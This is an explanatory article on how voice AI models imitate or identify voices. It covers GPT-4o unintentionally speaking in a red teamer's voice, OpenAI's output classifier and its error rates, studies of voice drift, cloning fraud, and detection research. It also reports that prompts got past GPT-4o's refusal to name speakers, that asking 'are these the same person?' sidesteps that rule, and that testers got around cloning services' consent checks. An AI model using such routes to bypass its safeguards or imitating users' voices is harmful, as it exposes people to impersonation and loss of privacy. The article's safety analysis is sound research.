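Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the audio tokens in a conversation. As with text, the model gives each possible next token a probability based on all the earlier ones:

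P(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. During training, the developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whichever token came next in a real recording. A person who was speaking a moment ago is usually still speaking, so the model predicts better if it continues the voice in the earlier tokens. This is why AudioLM could continue a stranger's voice from three seconds of audio. The formula doesn't distinguish the user's tokens from the assistant's, so the model has to learn from examples which voice belongs to which side.

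OpenAI used this ability on purpose. According to the GPT-4o card, OpenAI put a sample of the chosen voice in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, and trained the model to answer in that voice. Once the user starts talking, the context contains two voices, and the model should copy only the sample. If it produces a few tokens in the wrong voice, they become part of the context and could make the model more likely to continue in that voice.

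The model might also continue past its own turn into the user's. Text models sometimes do this, writing the user's next message after finishing their answer. A speech model that did the same would produce the user's next sentence, and the most probable voice for that sentence is the user's own. Kyutai's Moshi handles both voices at once. Défossez and colleagues trained it on both sides of conversations, so it can generate a whole dialogue, including the user's part, with no user present. In ordinary use, sound from the microphone replaces the user's part.

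A model can also copy a voice from its training data. Défossez and colleagues found the most repeated clip in their data and gave an early version of Moshi its first three seconds. The model reproduced the rest exactly in more than 98% of attempts. After they removed repeated clips from the data and retrained the model, they found no exact copies in 100,000 attempts. They tested only the most repeated clip, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model could reproduce a voice without also reproducing the words.

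### What happened in testing

In the clip that OpenAI published, GPT-4o shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the red teamer's. The model may have started to produce the user's side of the conversation, but one example can't establish the cause, and OpenAI gave no explanation. It called such instances "rare" without saying how many there were or in how many conversations.

Simon Willison chose the clip as his favorite and called the behavior a "now fixed" bug. He also inferred that the underlying model could produce almost any voice and that OpenAI had locked this ability down. "Locked down" is more accurate than "fixed" because, according to the card, unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", and OpenAI relied on separate software to end the conversation when it occurred.

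### Training, preset voices and a classifier

OpenAI's first safeguard, training GPT-4o on answers in the chosen voice, makes other voices improbable. But the model picks tokens at random, so across ChatGPT's many conversations it will occasionally pick an improbable one.

The second safeguard, the limit to preset voices, kept users from uploading a recording of someone and asking GPT-4o to speak like them. But a user could still play a recording into the microphone. The recorded voice would then enter the context as if the user had spoken, and the limit to preset voices would not stop the model from continuing in that voice.

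For such cases OpenAI relied on its separate classifier, which blocks any other voice while GPT-4o is speaking. OpenAI has not published the classifier's design. Programs of this kind usually turn a short stretch of speech into a vector called a speaker embedding, which a network computes in such a way that recordings of the same person give similar vectors. They then compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity,

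cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. If the similarity falls below a chosen threshold, the program reports a different speaker. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) uses such a threshold to detect gradual changes of voice within a single utterance. It also gives a proof that, under mild assumptions, errors become exponentially rarer as the gap in similarity between same-speaker and different-speaker segments grows. The hard cases for OpenAI's classifier should therefore be users who happen to sound like the preset voice.

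Apart from the lack of time, this task is about as easy as speaker recognition gets, because the classifier only has to verify one voice and OpenAI can generate as many samples of that voice as it likes. But it is hard to identify a speaker from a very short sound. Studies of voice consistency usually compare clips of two or three seconds, or about five to seven words. If OpenAI's classifier needs a similar amount, the user will hear a few words in the wrong voice before the conversation ends. The card gives no figure for the delay.

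### What the classifier's figures mean

OpenAI reported two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

Recall is the share of real deviations that set off an alarm:

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed deviations)

Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in all other languages together, and recall was 1.0 for both groups. OpenAI described this recall as catching "100% of meaningful deviations" from the system voice.

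The recall depends on which changes of voice count as "meaningful", a word the card does not define. According to *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, real cases of gradual drift are rare, ambiguous and costly to label. OpenAI had to decide how far a voice could drift before the change counted. Missing a clip with a slight shift would not have lowered the recall if the shift fell outside that definition.

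The test clips also varied in how closely they resembled the real failure. Some used one of OpenAI's other preset voices, and some were recordings of people. Others, which matter most, came from conversations in which GPT-4o had used a voice from the prompt. OpenAI gave one overall score, so outsiders can't tell how many clips were of this last kind.

The precision figure is harder to interpret than it looks because it depends on the mix of clips. Let d be the share of test clips that are deviations, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of normal clips that set off an alarm. With a recall of 1,

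precision = d / (d + (1 − d) × f)

and therefore

f = d × (1 − precision) / ((1 − d) × precision)

OpenAI published neither d nor the number of clips, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose half the test clips were deviations. A precision of 0.96 then implies a false-alarm rate of 0.04 / 0.96, or about 4.2%. Suppose also that one conversation in 10,000 deviates in real use. Among a million conversations, the classifier would correctly stop 100 and wrongly stop about 41,700. Its precision would fall from 96% in the test to about 0.24% in use.

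A different mix of test clips gives a very different result for the same published precision:

| Share of test clips that are deviations (assumed) | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 41,700 | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 4,600 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.042% | 420 | 19% |

A company would probably not tolerate a product that wrongly cut off one user in 24, so the first row may be too pessimistic, but the published figures are consistent with all three rows. The length of a conversation also matters, because OpenAI calculated its figures "over a conversation". If the false-alarm rate is 4.2% for a five-minute conversation and errors are independent, it rises to about 35% for a fifty-minute one.

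OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the classifier disconnects more non-English conversations than necessary, and called this a problem of product quality and usability. With the same half-and-half mix, a precision of 0.95 means a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, about a quarter higher than in English. That rate is an average over all non-English languages, and OpenAI's tests had shown that performance varied between languages, so the problem could be much worse for speakers of some of them.

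Still, too many false alarms are the better problem to have. A dropped call is annoying, whereas a missed deviation means that the assistant goes on talking in somebody else's voice. The recall of 1.0 is therefore the more important figure, and here the number of clips matters. Let m be the true miss rate. The chance of seeing no misses in n clips is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is the solution of

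(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

which is approximately m = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a perfect score on 100 clips, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, OpenAI would have needed about 3,000 deviating clips, and they would have to resemble the deviations that occur in real use.

Even if the classifier missed 3% of deviations, few would get through if deviations are rare. At one deviation in 10,000 conversations, it would miss three per million conversations. OpenAI's conclusion that the remaining risk is "minimal" is plausible on these assumptions, but it depends on how often GPT-4o strays from its voice, and OpenAI says only that this is "rare".

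### How often did Moshi stray?

The technical report on Moshi supplies such a rate for a different model. Kyutai's *Moshi open-source release* (2024) announced it on 18 September 2024, about six weeks after the GPT-4o card. Défossez and colleagues named the risk "unauthorized voice generation" too, and tested for it as follows:

1. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker.
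2. A speaker verification model, WavLM, computed an embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech.
3. They compared each embedding with the first segment of Moshi's voice and with the first segment of the other speaker's voice.
4. They counted a segment as a failure if it was closer to the other speaker. They left out segments from the first 15 seconds, so that Moshi's opening words would not be compared with themselves.

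Moshi's speech was closer to its own reference in 10,249 segments (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker in 133 (1.3%). The first share did not fall over time. It was 98.4% for segments that started 20 to 25 seconds into a conversation and 99.3% for those that started at 40 to 45 seconds.

Défossez and colleagues did not use a classifier to check the output. They relied on training data in which Moshi always had the same voice and the user's voice varied between examples. A single actor recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, and a text-to-speech system used that actor's voice for Moshi's side of more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. They concluded that a consistent voice in training was enough to make the model robust against speaking in the user's voice.

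The conclusion is a little too favorable. The 1.3% rate is per segment, and a conversation contains many segments. With twenty segments and independent errors, the chance of at least one failure would be about 23%. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that figure. Some of the 133 may also be measurement errors, for example when the two speakers already sounded alike, but nobody reports having listened to them to check.

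The test could also miss a switch to a third person's voice, because it checks only which of two voices a segment is closer to. Such a segment would pass if it were slightly closer to Moshi's reference. OpenAI's classifier would not have this problem because it compares the output with the approved voice alone. The Moshi test does have the advantage that its method and counts are public, so other researchers can repeat it.

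### Longer conversations and retrained models

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Moshi and three other full-duplex models in conversations of up to ten minutes, rather than 45 seconds. For each model, they ran 90 conversations with a simulated user, a language model speaking through a synthetic voice. They compared the model's voice in each later minute with its voice in the first minute.

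| Model | Similarity in the second minute | Similarity in the last minute measured | Words garbled in that last minute | Conversations left to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.734 | 15.5% | 27 |
| Moshi | 0.682 | 0.560 | 6.4% | 11 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.284 | 97.9% | 49 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.234 | 98.7% | 12 |

(The last minute measured is the ninth for Moshi and the tenth for the others. "Words garbled" is the word error rate between the text that the model meant to speak and a transcript of what it said.)

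The lowest similarities come from minutes in which speech had broken down almost completely into noise, which wouldn't resemble any voice. PersonaPlex is more informative because its voice changed earlier. By the seventh minute its similarity had dropped to 0.437, while its word error rate was still only 17.6%. PersonaPlex takes its voice from a sample at the start and keeps only the last four minutes of context. Its similarity held up fairly well for four minutes and then fell quickly, which is consistent with the sample dropping out of the context. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model and kept the opening of the context permanently available, similarity over the last two minutes rose from 0.337 to 0.617.

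Moshi's smaller decline is harder to judge. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) cut long recordings into two-second pieces and found that similarity to the reference decreased even in recordings of real people, so part of any decline comes from the measurement. Kim and colleagues compared each model only with its own earlier voice, so their results don't show whether any model came to sound more like the user. The simulated user spoke in the same synthetic voice throughout, so comparing the models with that voice would have been easy.

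Further training can also make a previously stable voice less consistent. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes adding new voices to Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that takes in and produces speech. The method was LoRA, which retrains a model by adjusting a small set of extra weights. Before the retraining, the model kept its preset voice "Aiden" whether a question arrived as text or speech, with similarities of 0.993 and 0.994. Afterwards, when the question was spoken in English, Aiden's similarity fell to 0.74, and that of a newly added English voice fell from 0.995 to 0.81.

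The model had switched to a third voice, that of a Chinese speaker from the new training data. With one training speaker per language, 59 of 60 answers to spoken English questions were closest to that speaker's voice. The measuring tool could hardly tell this speaker from another of the model's presets, which makes the identification less certain. Training for longer did not help, but adding a second speaker for each language and including spoken questions in the same language in half of the examples brought the similarity for the new English voice back to 0.988. With only one speaker per language, the same spoken questions made the problem worse, and the voice began to drift in answers to written questions too.

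A test that checks only for the user's voice could miss this kind of failure. The experiment also suggests that developers should repeat their voice tests after every round of training, with spoken questions, because written ones revealed no problem at first.

### A model that listens while it speaks

GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default in July 2026, offers nine predefined voices. OpenAI does not describe the safeguards meant to keep it from imitating a real person. The GPT-Live card mentions output checks during a conversation that can steer or interrupt the model or end the call, but it doesn't specify whether any of these checks still compares the voice with the chosen preset.

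GPT-Live's design could make the assistant more likely to copy the user's voice. GPT-4o received the user's speech in separate turns, but GPT-Live may receive it while it is speaking, so the user's voice can be among the most recent sounds in its context as it generates its next words. The microphone may also pick up the assistant's voice from the phone's loudspeaker, which puts both voices into the user's audio. Défossez and colleagues prepared Moshi for this by mixing a faint, delayed copy of its own voice into the user's side of some training examples. The design could also help if the model receives the two sides as separate streams, as Moshi does, because it then always has a label for whose voice is whose. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-Live works this way.

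Red teamers tested early versions of GPT-Live without safety training or the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI described the model's behavior on voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default", which would be a clear improvement on GPT-4o, but published no deviation rate. In particular, the published results don't show whether GPT-Live keeps its own voice as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had people compare it with the older voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes, the span in which PersonaPlex failed to keep its voice. GPT-Live may well keep its voice for that long, and a test like the one by Kim and colleagues, with a comparison to the user's voice added, could show whether it does.

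## What harm has voice imitation done, and what limits it?

In the best-documented cases, people deliberately copied someone's voice, and where the software is known, it was made for voice cloning. Nobody appears to have traced a fraud to an assistant that imitated its user's voice by accident.

### The Biden robocall

The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 is unusually well documented. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States, obtained emails and payment records and questioned the man responsible. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the sequence of events.

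Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script telling Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" rather than vote in the state's presidential primary. On a Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician familiar with AI, who sent back two recordings in a voice like President Biden's within 76 minutes. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. On Sunday evening, two days before the vote, a calling company placed 9,581 calls with the recording. The audio-security firm Pindrop analyzed the recording and concluded that it was made with the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs, and NBC News reported the same after speaking to the magician.

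Besides using an imitated voice, Kramer faked the caller ID so that phones showed the number of a former state party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, an offense that does not depend on what the message says. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defense argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Neither case ended with a penalty for the imitation itself. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI and that he would not pay the fine. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, and it is unclear whether the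 calls kept anyone from voting.

### Impersonated officials

In February 2025, callers imitating Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which the police later traced and froze. That May the FBI warned that people had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the name of senior US officials. In July the Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and had left voice messages for at least two of them.

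These cases are less certain than the robocall because press accounts did not name the software. The voices could have come from a cloning service, a free program or something else.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the bureau's first annual internet crime report to give figures for AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses. That is about 4% of the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI that year, which totaled $20.877 billion according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

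The $893 million covers fake profiles, forged identity documents and videos as well as cloned voices, though it is often quoted in discussions of voice cloning. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of it, or 71%, came from investment scams. About $30 million more came from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a company's executives or suppliers, using either AI-written emails or cloned voices. AARP, the organization for older Americans, mentions cloned voices in "family in distress" calls and puts older adults' share of the losses from all kinds of AI scams at $352 million.

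Americans lost $8.6 billion to investment scams in total. iTnews takes AI's small share of this as a sign that most victims cannot recognize AI, but it could equally mean that most scammers didn't need it. The FBI says the AI figures may be too low. That is plausible, but they could also be too high, because a complaint records what the victim believed. Victims may report an ordinary scam when a perfect clone fooled them, or blame AI when the caller was a human impostor on a bad line.

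### Can listeners tell?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested 604 listeners using ElevenLabs clones of 220 speakers' voices. One group of 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

The other 304 heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI. When a pair combined a real voice with its clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two speakers who sounded alike. This second task is closer to what a fraud victim faces, because a father who thinks he hears his daughter crying is not wondering whether software produced the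 sound.

In later studies of the first task, listeners performed closer to chance. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a repeat with 50 more listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Synthetic voices that weren't copied from anyone were much easier to spot. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30, who correctly classified 54% of voices and 65% of faces. For voices, the listeners' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

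These two results are less independent than they look, because Ivory and colleagues reused the recordings made for the earlier study. That also casts doubt on one of their findings, that listeners who paid attention to breathing did slightly better. Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from the real and the cloned recordings alike. With eight possible cues tested, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold by luck is

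1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

if the tests are independent. It would be a mistake to advise the public to listen for breaths on this evidence.

Training doesn't seem to help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played labeled recordings to 30 Mandarin speakers for about 12 minutes. Afterwards, the listeners' brain activity differed between human and cloned speech, but their answers barely improved. Knowing the speaker isn't reliable protection. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that listeners recognized that a professor's voice was cloned in only 37% of cases, even though they knew the professor. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) found a similar figure, 37.5%, for recordings of scam calls, but had only 22 participants.

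*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) provides some evidence that clones are less convincing. In the study, 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgments about the voices of 100 public figures, and in 41% of responses they heard a clone and its real speaker as different people. But they also heard two real recordings of one speaker as different people in 31% of responses, so cloning added only 10 percentage points. Differences in the recordings probably explain much of the contrast with the 83% found by Barrington and colleagues. Tang and Groh used different interviews and podcasts, whereas the earlier study's speakers recorded all their clips for a single dataset, presumably with the same microphone.

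Listeners in the Tang and Groh study also mistook two different real people for the same person in 26% of responses when the two matched in gender, age bracket and broad accent group. Some victims who report hearing a relative's cloned voice may therefore have heard a human stranger.

Participants in most of these experiments knew that some voices were artificial, whereas a scammer gives no warning. But they could judge only by the sound, while a person who gets a suspicious call can hang up and dial the relative's usual number, which works however good the clone is.

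### How much does a locked assistant prevent?

Barrington and colleagues report that instant voice cloning from ElevenLabs costs as little as $5 a month. Yang and colleagues cloned voices with GPT-SoVITS, a free open-source program that needs little computing power. Anyone can run a program like this without a company's permission.

Commercial services can at least ask for the speaker's consent. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* presented the results of a 2025 test in which the nonprofit tried to clone voices without proper permission. Its findings on consent were:

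| Service | What it required | How well this worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Ticking a box, or a similar statement, to confirm the right to clone the voice | No technical check |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Testers played an existing recording from a computer |
| Descript | Reading out a specific consent statement | Somewhat effective, but a clone from another service could read the statement |

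IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) describes the tick-box services, and NBC Miami explains how users can get around the other two services' checks. Descript's weakness matters most for policy, because even a careful company's check can fail if a careless competitor clones the voice first. The test is more than a year old, and the companies may have changed their procedures since.

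Keeping ChatGPT to preset voices would not have stopped the Biden robocall, which needed only one short recording that any of these services could supply. The restriction might prevent more harm in live conversations. OpenAI opened the full-duplex model to outside developers on 10 September, with support for phone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The voice layer costs $0.05 a minute, so a ten-minute call costs 50 cents plus the charge for the text model behind it. If customers could freely upload a voice, one criminal could hold hundreds of such calls at once, each in the voice of a different person's relative.

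A criminal can already build something similar by chaining speech recognition, a language model and a cloning tool, though the pauses may reveal that the caller is fake. OpenAI's restriction therefore gives some protection against convincing live calls, as long as open models lag behind. Customers who want a custom voice must ask OpenAI's sales department about eligibility and how to request one. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement what proof of consent it requires, so outsiders can't tell whether its check is any stronger than Descript's.

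### Sky

A consent check would not have settled the dispute over Sky, one of the five voices ChatGPT had offered since 2023. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" that day.

Johansson said in a statement on 20 May that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he approached her agent again two days before the demonstration, and she called the voice "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied any imitation. It said another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice and had been cast before the company approached Johansson. The Washington Post reviewed documents that supported this account of the casting. NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University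 to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Their software rated Johansson's voice as closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as closer still.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice, and the actress who recorded Sky had agreed to do so. OpenAI's voice classifier could not have blocked Sky, because Sky was an approved voice. The complaint was about the company's choice of that voice. American law has some precedent for such a complaint. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial that used a sound-alike, whom the ad agency had hired after Midler turned the job down. OpenAI also approached Johansson, but the comparison is weaker because it had cast Sky's actress before doing so.

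### Watermarks and laws

Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has put SynthID, an inaudible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, into supported GPT-Live audio, and anyone can check a file with its public verification tool. This could help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording, but it is little use to somebody on the phone, who has no file to upload and perhaps a minute to decide. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whether the watermark survives a phone line or re-recording. A missing watermark also does not prove that a voice is real, because the voice may come from a program that never adds one. Software that tries to detect clones without a watermark is also unreliable. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes the problem as largely unresolved, because new cloning methods keep appearing.

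The FCC ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" apply to AI-generated voices. Callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling closed a possible loophole, but it covers phone calls and may not apply to voice messages on an app like Signal. Enforcing it also depends on finding the caller and making them pay.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including a simulation of it, against unauthorized commercial use. It also allows lawsuits against suppliers of tools whose primary purpose is producing people's voices or likenesses without authorization. A general assistant hardly fits that description, and a cloning service with many legitimate customers can argue that it doesn't either. Members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a similar right nationwide,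 in April 2025 after an earlier version stalled.

Laws on political deepfakes also face a constitutional obstacle. In September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's law probably discriminates by viewpoint, because it treats equally deceptive material differently depending on whether it attacks or promotes a candidate. The ruling protects only the committee that sued and its treasurer, according to the Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The case was about altered pictures in mailings, but the same reasoning could apply to a cloned voice.

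The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable way, and requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Both duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies until February 2027 to add the marks for systems already on the market. These duties should make honest uses easier to recognize, but scammers already breaking fraud laws have no reason to label their calls.

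## Can a model tell who is speaking?

A model can copy a voice without being able to identify the speaker. To name the speaker, it also needs information that links the voice to a name.

### Where the name comes from

A model may have learned to link a voice to a name in training, since interviews and speeches online usually have titles or captions that name the speaker. Someone can also supply the link in the conversation by uploading a recording labeled "Anna" or saying "Hi, this is Anna." The model then has to match later speech to that sample. An assistant could also pass a recording to separate speaker-recognition software that has a database of named voices.

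For private individuals, the more realistic danger is that someone will match their voice against a sample or a database. Few public recordings identify a school nurse or a delivery driver by name, so a model has probably not learned their voices. But an employer or a former partner may well have a voice message from them, and one message can serve as a sample.

A model can sometimes identify a speaker from the words alone. In *Reasoning LLM Improves Speaker Recognition in Long-form TV Dramas* (2026), a language model receives a list of characters and the surrounding dialogue, and has to identify who speaks a given line. If one character says "Thanks, Alice," the reply is probably Alice's. A description of someone's voice is a much weaker clue. In an example from *PALM-Bench* (2026), the model Qwen3-Omni identified a speaker as "Amy" because her clear, fast and expressive female voice fit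 Amy's profile, but that description would also fit thousands of other women.

### The rule for GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify anyone by their voice, so it should refuse to name even a celebrity saying an ordinary sentence. The model may name a speaker if the content of the recording explicitly identifies them, and it may name the source of a famous quotation. For example, if a random person says "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should answer Abraham Lincoln.

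Strictly speaking, the Lincoln answer is wrong, since Lincoln is not the person talking. But it shows that GPT-4o may use anything a transcript would contain and may not use information found only in the sound. The older chain of models had the same limit automatically.

OpenAI gave three reasons for the rule: the privacy of private individuals, obscure recordings of public figures, and surveillance. The second helps explain why the rule also covers celebrities. Naming an actor heard in a film trailer reveals no secret, but naming the same actor in a leaked phone call may. An exception for celebrities would also require the model to recognize the speaker before deciding whether to answer.

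OpenAI's probe includes some requests that GPT-4o should refuse and others that it should answer. From an early version to the released one, correct refusals rose from 0.83 to 0.98 and correct compliance from 0.70 to 0.83. (OpenAI's text gives gains of 14 and 12 points, presumably because it rounded the scores.) The released model still failed to refuse about 2% of the requests it should have refused, and it failed about one allowed request in six. Failing an allowed request hardly matters to somebody asking about Lincoln, but it matters more to a deaf user who wants to know which people introduced themselves in a recording.

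GPT-4o's score of 0.98 measures refusal, not whether the model could have named the speaker. A model can score perfectly by refusing, whether it recognizes everyone or can't tell any two voices apart, so the score doesn't show how much a user could learn by getting around the refusal.

### Twelve public figures

In *The Model Hears You* (2025), He, Qi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could identify speakers by their voices. They started with 150 clips of each of 12 public figures, taken from YouTube videos that premiered after GPT-4o's training data ended. They removed every clip whose speaker GPT-4o could name from the transcript alone. Then they asked the model to identify the speakers, using five different system prompts, and counted the majority answer.

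These prompts got past most of the safety training. GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the requests, depending on the person. When it answered, it recognized Donald Trump every time, Kamala Harris 72% of the time and Barack Obama 64%. It recognized the poet Ocean Vuong least often, at 11.5%, and the simple average across the 12 people was about 51%.

Some of this success may still come from the words. The filter removed clips that GPT-4o could identify from the text alone, but kept those it could identify by combining the topic with a general impression of the voice. GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% for Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, and fairly few young American men explain mathematics on YouTube. Having other people read the same transcripts aloud would have shown whether GPT-4o was recognizing the speaker's own voice or relying on these broader clues. The accuracy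 figures also don't count how often GPT-4o misidentified other speakers as Trump. Even so, it had almost certainly learned what some of these people sound like.

He and colleagues warn that the same ability may affect private people, but their experiment doesn't show this. Even a poet has public readings online labeled with his name. To identify someone with no such recordings, a model has to compare voices.

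### Comparing two voices

Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, gave models pairs of clips from VoxCeleb1, a collection of YouTube recordings of 1,251 celebrities. The models had to decide whether the same person was speaking in both clips and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. The usual measure for this task is the equal error rate. To find it, researchers adjust the confidence required for a match until the system wrongly accepts different-speaker pairs at the same rate as it wrongly rejects same-speaker pairs. Guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

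*TS-SP* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Omni on cleaned versions of the same lists, before and after extra training. The hard list has no male-female pairs.

| System | Source | Error, standard list | Error, hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Thebaud and colleagues | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Li and colleagues | 32.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o audio | Thebaud and colleagues | 22.6% | 38.9% |
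| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained to compare speakers | Li and colleagues | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| TinyLLaMA with speaker embeddings | Thebaud and colleagues | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated system | Thebaud and colleagues | 0.9% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o's error rate rises steeply on the hard list, which suggests that it often relied on whether the speakers were the same gender. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) found a similar pattern with written descriptions of voices. The open model Kimi-Audio identified gender correctly 95% of the time, but chose the correct description over a near match only 49% of the time. The comparison may understate what the chat models can do, because they used at most 16 different confidence values.

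GPT-4o can name Trump but struggles to compare two clips, even though identification is normally the harder task. A chat model can name a famous speaker from an association it learned in training, without comparing recordings. Comparing two unfamiliar voices is a separate skill that developers have had little reason to train.

GPT-4o also rarely declined to compare voices, failing to give a usable answer for only 0.05% of the pairs. OpenAI's rule covers the question "who is this?", but someone with a labeled recording can learn the name by asking "are these the same person?" In this test, the model's poor accuracy protected the speakers more than its refusals did.

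That protection is easy to remove from an open model. Li and colleagues used two graphics processors to reduce Qwen2.5-Omni's error rate from 32.0% to 4.4%, though it was still about 17% on a set of Chinese celebrities. Thebaud and colleagues connected ECAPA-TDNN to TinyLLaMA, a small language model, and trained the combination on one processor. The error rate was 3.6% after training on only 12.4 hours of speech, although ECAPA-TDNN had already been trained on a much larger collection.

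*Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models under more varied conditions. Without extra training, the models' accuracy ranged from chance to about 74%. Training improved Kimi-Audio in every condition. For example, when the two recordings of a speaker were more than ten years apart, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. After training, it beat ECAPA-TDNN on clips shorter than two seconds (81% to 79%) but trailed it in all the other conditions.

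### Telling a household apart

Software that takes meeting notes has to tell speakers apart, even if it doesn't identify them. In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models can detect a change of voice. They took five turns by one speaker from each of 606 dialogues and tested the original alongside two altered versions, one with a turn converted to a voice of the opposite gender and one with a turn converted to a similar voice. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly found no change in 74% of the originals. It detected 72% of the gender switches but only 39% of the changes to a similar voice.

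The model did better when it could compare voices directly. When asked which of three clips best matched a speaker, it was right 82% of the time. Dedicated methods had the same difficulty with yes-or-no decisions, but the best of them chose the right clip 99% of the time. Part of the problem is therefore deciding how different two clips must be to count as two people. When Lee and colleagues added the other speakers' lines as text, models performed much worse and missed even obvious gender switches. Software that takes meeting notes may therefore credit a remark to the wrong person, and the error may be hard to notice if the conversation still makes sense.

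On a shared assistant, such a mistake can reveal a secret. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxPrivacy*, tested nine models on 7,107 examples in English and Chinese. In each, one person tells the assistant something private, and then either the same person or someone else asks about it. The test has three levels:

1. The speaker tells the assistant not to share the information with anyone, so it should refuse every later request.
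2. The speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", so the assistant should tell that speaker but nobody else.
3. The speaker gives no instruction, and the assistant has to realize that a worry about medical results, for example, is private.

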